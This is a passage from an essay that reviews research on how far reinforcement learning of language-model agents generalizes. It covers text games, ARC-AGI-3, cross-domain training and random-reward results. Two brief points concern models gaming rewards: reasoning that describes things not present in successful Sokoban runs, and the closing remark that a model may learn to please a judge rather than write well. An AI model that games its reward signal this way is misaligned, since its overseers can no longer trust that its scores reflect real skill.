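Most of this evidence comes from problems that a model answers in a single turn, but Yao's claim is about agents, which act many times before they find out whether they have succeeded. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with half a billion parameters on both kinds of task.

In the one-turn task, the model chose between two gambles labelled with professions, such as teacher and engineer, where the riskier-sounding profession had the riskier payoff. On new professions, the version that could think scored 100%, against 81% for a version that couldn't. It also did better when the researchers reversed the payoffs, scoring 68% against 56%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets over several turns, thinking made almost no difference, with scores of 21.5% and 20.7%. When the puzzle's symbols were changed, the thinking version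 did worse, at 18.8% against 26.2%. Its thoughts in Sokoban had shrunk from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 rounds of training.

Thoughts can shrink because an agent is learning to act well without them, as Hanna and Corrado's theory predicts. This fits the one-turn task, where the thoughts shrank from 66 tokens to 18 although the score was perfect, but not Sokoban, where the agent still failed about four times in five. Wang and colleagues suspect that a reward at the end of a long task cannot distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. They found successful attempts in which the thoughts described things that weren't there. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes a related argument about single answers. It measures how much a model relies on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the answer changes.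 It finds that adding a reward for this reliance increases it without reducing accuracy.

The follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, describes a failure that is harder to notice, in which a model's thoughts stay varied but lose their connection to the problem in front of it. To detect this, Wang and colleagues take a thought and guess which of the current problems most probably produced it. If the guesses are no better than chance, the thoughts are boilerplate. They trace the failure to problems on which all of the model's attempts earn nearly the same reward, which leaves RL little basis for favoring one attempt over another. Training also includes pressures to keep the model near its starting point and its outputs diverse. Because these pressures act in the same way on every problem, they gradually make the thoughts less specific to each one.

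Their remedy is to skip problems with little variation in reward. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the best Sokoban score from 12.9% to 28.9%. The choice of algorithm could matter even more. On FrozenLake, a navigation game with slippery ground, the same model peaked at 67% with PPO and at 23% with a newer algorithm, Dr. GRPO. These are small models in simple games, and larger ones may be less sensitive. Still, the algorithm mattered here even though every run had a pretrained model and the option to think, the conditions under which Yao suggests that the algorithm "might be the most trivial part".

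More recent agents show that thinking less can also be an improvement. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, found that one thought often supports several later actions. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to skip a thought when the actions after it were about as probable without it. On WebShop, the model produced 80% less thinking text than with ordinary fine-tuning and RL, at a similar success rate. ReAct already let the model decide when to think in ALFWorld and WebShop, so in this respect the newer agents are closer to Yao's original design than agents that think before every action.

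The same experiment roughly shows how RL on WebShop has changed since ReAct. In the 2022 comparison, adding RL to imitation changed the success rate from 29.1% to 28.7%. Cheng and colleagues' model went from 15.6% to 45.4% with imitation and then to 53.4% with RL, matching the best of the much larger models they prompted in the ReAct style. Under Yao's account, the difference would come from the newer agent's far stronger initial language model and its ability to think before acting. The training methods had also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

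## How far reinforcement learning now generalizes, and why

Whether Yao is right that RL now generalizes depends on what "generalizes" means. It can mean that one recipe works on many tasks, that training on one task helps an agent learn another, or that a trained agent can handle a game it has never seen without further training. Training CALM in one game did not help it learn another or let it play another immediately.

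A training recipe can work on more tasks without producing a more general agent. *PriorZero* (2026) applies RL to a pretrained language model in four Jericho games, including Zork I. A second network, called a world model, estimates the value of situations, and these estimates guide the language model's training. This training improved the language model's play in all four games, whereas Yao had kept the language model in CALM frozen. But each game needed its own training run.

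### Training in one domain, testing in another

Researchers who train language agents have seldom measured transfer. According to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), most test their agents on tasks and interfaces much like those used in training. The more systematic evidence comes from problems that a model answers in a single turn.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and "simulation", which mostly means working out what a program does without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested each model on all six domains.

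The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from other domains, but they improved little at logic, simulation and table problems unless the training included them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models' pretraining data contained far more mathematics, code and science, so RL on almost anything could bring that knowledge out. Their explanation is close to Yao's view of priors, but they did not measure how much of the pretraining text came from each domain.

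Difficulty might also explain the pattern. Within mathematics and code, training in other domains raised scores on the easier tests, but raised them much less on AIME24 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming). Gains were also among the smallest on ARC-AGI's grid puzzles, where the base models had some of the lowest starting scores.

The choice of training problems affected transfer too. Training a model only on the harder mathematics problems, instead of the full range of difficulty, raised its AIME24 score from 15.8% to 21.7%. But it lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

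Cheng and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on all six domains together and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team had trained from the same base model mainly on mathematics.

| Test | Trained on six domains | Trained mainly on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 34.9% | 47.5% |
| GPQA-diamond (science) | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.3% | 22.0% |
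| HiTab (tables) | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 45.2% | 0.5% |

The two teams used different training methods and amounts of data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it is hard to see how a model could learn a general reasoning skill from mathematics and still achieve almost nothing on a logic puzzle.

In the smaller experiment, a model trained on all 18,000 problems from the combined domains generally matched or beat the model that specialized in the domain being tested. A laboratory that applies Yao's recipe to five tasks therefore doesn't need five specialized models, even if there is little transfer between the tasks, but it does need training data for each one.

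### Games the agent has not seen

Text games give the most direct comparison with Yao's early work. Microsoft's *TALES* tests language models on several collections of these games. OpenAI's o3, the best model on its leaderboard, scored 100% on simple games generated by TextWorld and 88% on ALFWorld, but only about 16% on Jericho's human-written games. Yao's CALM had averaged 9.4% on a selection of Jericho games after a million training steps on each, so o3 did better without that training.

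DeepSeek-R1's result on the same leaderboard is awkward for Yao. R1 is one of the models whose success the essay credits to the recipe, but it scored 1% on Jericho and 0% on ALFWorld. Overall, it scored lower than Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without R1's training in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.5% with thinking and 52.1% without it. In early 2025, RL that made models better at reasoning did not reliably make them better at text games. The leaderboard lists no model newer than 2025.

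*TextQuests* (2025), by Long Phan and colleagues, tests models on 25 commercial text games from Infocom and measures progress through each game's necessary steps. According to the researchers' Hugging Face article (2025), each model had up to 500 steps per game, once with the official hints and once without. All the leading models struggled with the maze in Zork I. Some misremembered where they had dropped an object or could not retrace their route down a cliff they had climbed. Common sense would not have helped much with these errors, since the models had lost track of their own actions.

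Walkthroughs of these games are all over the internet, so it is hard to call the games new to a model. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text-based adventure game*, a 2026 blog post, describes a ten-room dungeon that its author wrote from scratch to avoid this problem. Models failed to complete it for four months, until Claude Opus 5 finished it in 76 turns, where the minimum possible is 48. The author's software made the model state and revise hypotheses around every action, and kept a map for it. A walkthrough can't explain this result, but it is one success by one model, and the author had spent those months improving the software.

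ARC-AGI-3 removes most of the language as well. Its games are abstract and turn-based, and the player gets no instructions and must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, designed the games to require only very basic knowledge, and human testers could solve all of them. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July 2026. By November 20, ARC Prize's leaderboard showed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

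Some of this rise came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model selects. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with that harness, but reached 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between actions and summarized long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* likewise attributes the earlier model's 7.8% to the loss of its reasoning after each action. OpenAI also reported the effect of the set-up in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

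This is evidence about Yao's fourth premise. A thought can help with later actions only while it stays in the context, so a harness that deletes it removes the benefit. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, because the second harness also stored the model's history differently. Astra still scored 96.7% with that harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

Yao's ingredients don't guarantee success either. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%, although it solved 82% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which aren't interactive. Both models presumably had language pretraining, RL and some ability to reason. A less favourable harness may explain part of the gap, but model size and the choice of training tasks probably matter too. The public can play 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so a developer could train a model on similar ones. A high score would then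 show transfer between related games more than an ability to handle something entirely new.

Some agents start badly in a new game and improve as they play, without any change to their weights. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), one model plays and another writes it a list of commands for the next attempt. On Balances, a Jericho game left out of the system's training, the score rose from 10 to 25 over six attempts. In a puzzle with a pair of scales, the second model first suggested adding a silver coin to one side. That made the side too heavy, and the model inferred that the silver coin should replace a bronze one. CALM's value network could learn from such a failure only through many small changes to its weights.

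Robotics is also an area where OpenAI once needed specialized models. Some companies now use general-purpose language models to control robots directly, without training the models for the particular task.

These scores show what the models can do, but not whether pretraining or RL produced the ability, because developers change both from one model to the next. Separating their effects requires comparing the same model before and after RL.

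### What RL adds to a base model

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and RL raises its success rate on one to 80% but lowers the other to zero. With a single attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 40%. With a hundred attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one. RL has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

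Yue and colleagues found this kind of pattern in real models. RL improved scores when models had few attempts, but base models caught up when they had many. RL training also often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

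Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found in *ProRL* (2025) that longer RL training produced strategies that the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling, especially in domains where the base model was weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can go beyond the base model if the training follows a suitable curriculum.

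Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. On AIME24, their 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage over its base model at 64 attempts, but their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. On Zebra Puzzle, which the base models had probably seen less of in pretraining, RL extended the range of solvable problems at both sizes. Making the trained model's outputs more varied also improved its results with many attempts, so some of the narrowing may come from repetitive sampling rather than lost knowledge.

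The dispute is partly about what it means for a model to "already" have an ability. A player who types random commands will eventually win a text game without knowing how to win. An agent that books a flight or edits a company's files may get only one attempt, so raising its success rate from 5% to 80% is a real gain. If RL mostly makes a base model's better outputs more frequent, as Yue and colleagues' result suggests, then the priors matter at least as much as Yao thinks. But "RL finally generalizes" would then be misleading, because most of the generality would come from pretraining.

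In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues took the comparison to an extreme by rewarding models at random. GRPO, the usual algorithm in this research, has a model write several answers to each problem, then makes those that earn more than the group's average reward more likely. Random rewards are no more likely to favor a correct answer than a wrong one, yet Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate. It improved even when rewarded for incorrect answers. Models from other families improved much less, so the effect depended on what the model had learned before RL, as in the comparison of Qwen and Llama on Countdown.

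Qwen's results may come from memorized answers rather than good reasoning habits. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that the training activates memorized answers, and identifies layers of the network that are involved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses problems from datasets that aren't among Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources. It argues instead that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are, through a rule in the algorithm that limits the size of each update.

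Whatever the cause, the finding weakens the evidence for transfer. Cheng and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 models, and they link their mathematics results to Shao and colleagues' work. If random rewards can raise a Qwen model's mathematics score, then an improvement after training on tables need not mean that the model learned anything from the tables. Training on the same tables with random rewards would be a useful control. This doubt applies less to the logic puzzle results, because training in other domains did little to improve scores on them.

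### Whether the algorithm is trivial

Yao suggested in the essay that the algorithm might be the most trivial part, and in 2026 called it relatively simple. Yue and colleagues' results partly support this, since the six RL algorithms they compared performed similarly. But they also found that all six were far from making full use of the base model, so a better algorithm could still matter.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the question with more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They separated how good a model eventually becomes from how quickly it gets there. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, gives their formula for the reward r after an amount of computation C:

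r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r₀ is the reward before training and A is the ceiling that training approaches. C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two training methods both start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 70% and a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours. After 1,000 hours, the first method leads by 40% to 30%, and a researcher who stopped there would choose it, even though the second leads by 60% to 58% after 16,000 hours.

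Khatri and colleagues found that methods differ in their performance ceilings. Many of the details debated in papers on RL algorithms, such as how to normalize rewards or average the training loss, mostly affected how fast models improved, as did the order of the training problems. Longer outputs and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. Model size mattered most. A much larger model surpassed one with 8 billion parameters while using a sixth of the RL computation.

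This supports Yao's order of priorities, but "trivial" is too strong. A lower ceiling is permanent, and speed matters a great deal when a single run takes 100,000 GPU-hours, as Khatri and colleagues' longest did. Their work also mainly covers problems with a single checkable answer. *RAGEN-2* showed that the choice of algorithm mattered a great deal in the multi-turn game FrozenLake.

### Learning from less, and tasks without a score

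Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that current models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student because developers train them on every competition problem they can find.

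Sutskever also argued that evolution may have given people good priors for seeing and moving, but can't have done so for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. If people still learn these more reliably and from fewer examples than models do, they may have a better way of learning, which would make the algorithm the important component after all.

Yao's broad definition of a prior offers a partial reply. A person who starts to program already has a language and many years of experience, which both count as priors in Yao's sense even though evolution did not supply them. But a large model has read far more than any person has. If priors depended only on the amount of experience, the model should learn faster. It often didn't, at least in 2025, which suggests that people got more out of their experience, but Yao does not explain how in his essay.

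Evidence from 2026 at first supported Sutskever. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the research group Epoch AI had models play an obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers, up to 30 times while taking notes. The models' scores stayed roughly flat. Even a strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21.

This changed within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the best models, starting with GPT-6 Astra, now score above the median human. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Sutskever's claim is therefore much weaker for learning within a new game. It may still hold for learning overall,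 because the models reached this point only after far more training than any human player has had.

The game results don't cover tasks without a clear score. Earthborne Rangers counts objectives, and ARC Prize describes its games as having closed-ended goals and rules that involve no chance. According to SemiAnalysis, reasoning models had struggled to improve on tasks without a clear score.

RL can work on some questions whose answers can't be strictly checked. For science questions, Cheng and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether an answer meant the same as a reference answer, and RL with this reward worked. This method covers some of the long-form question answering on Yao's list, but not creative writing. A story can be good without resembling any reference, and a model trained to maximize a judge's score may learn what the judge scores highly instead of how to write.
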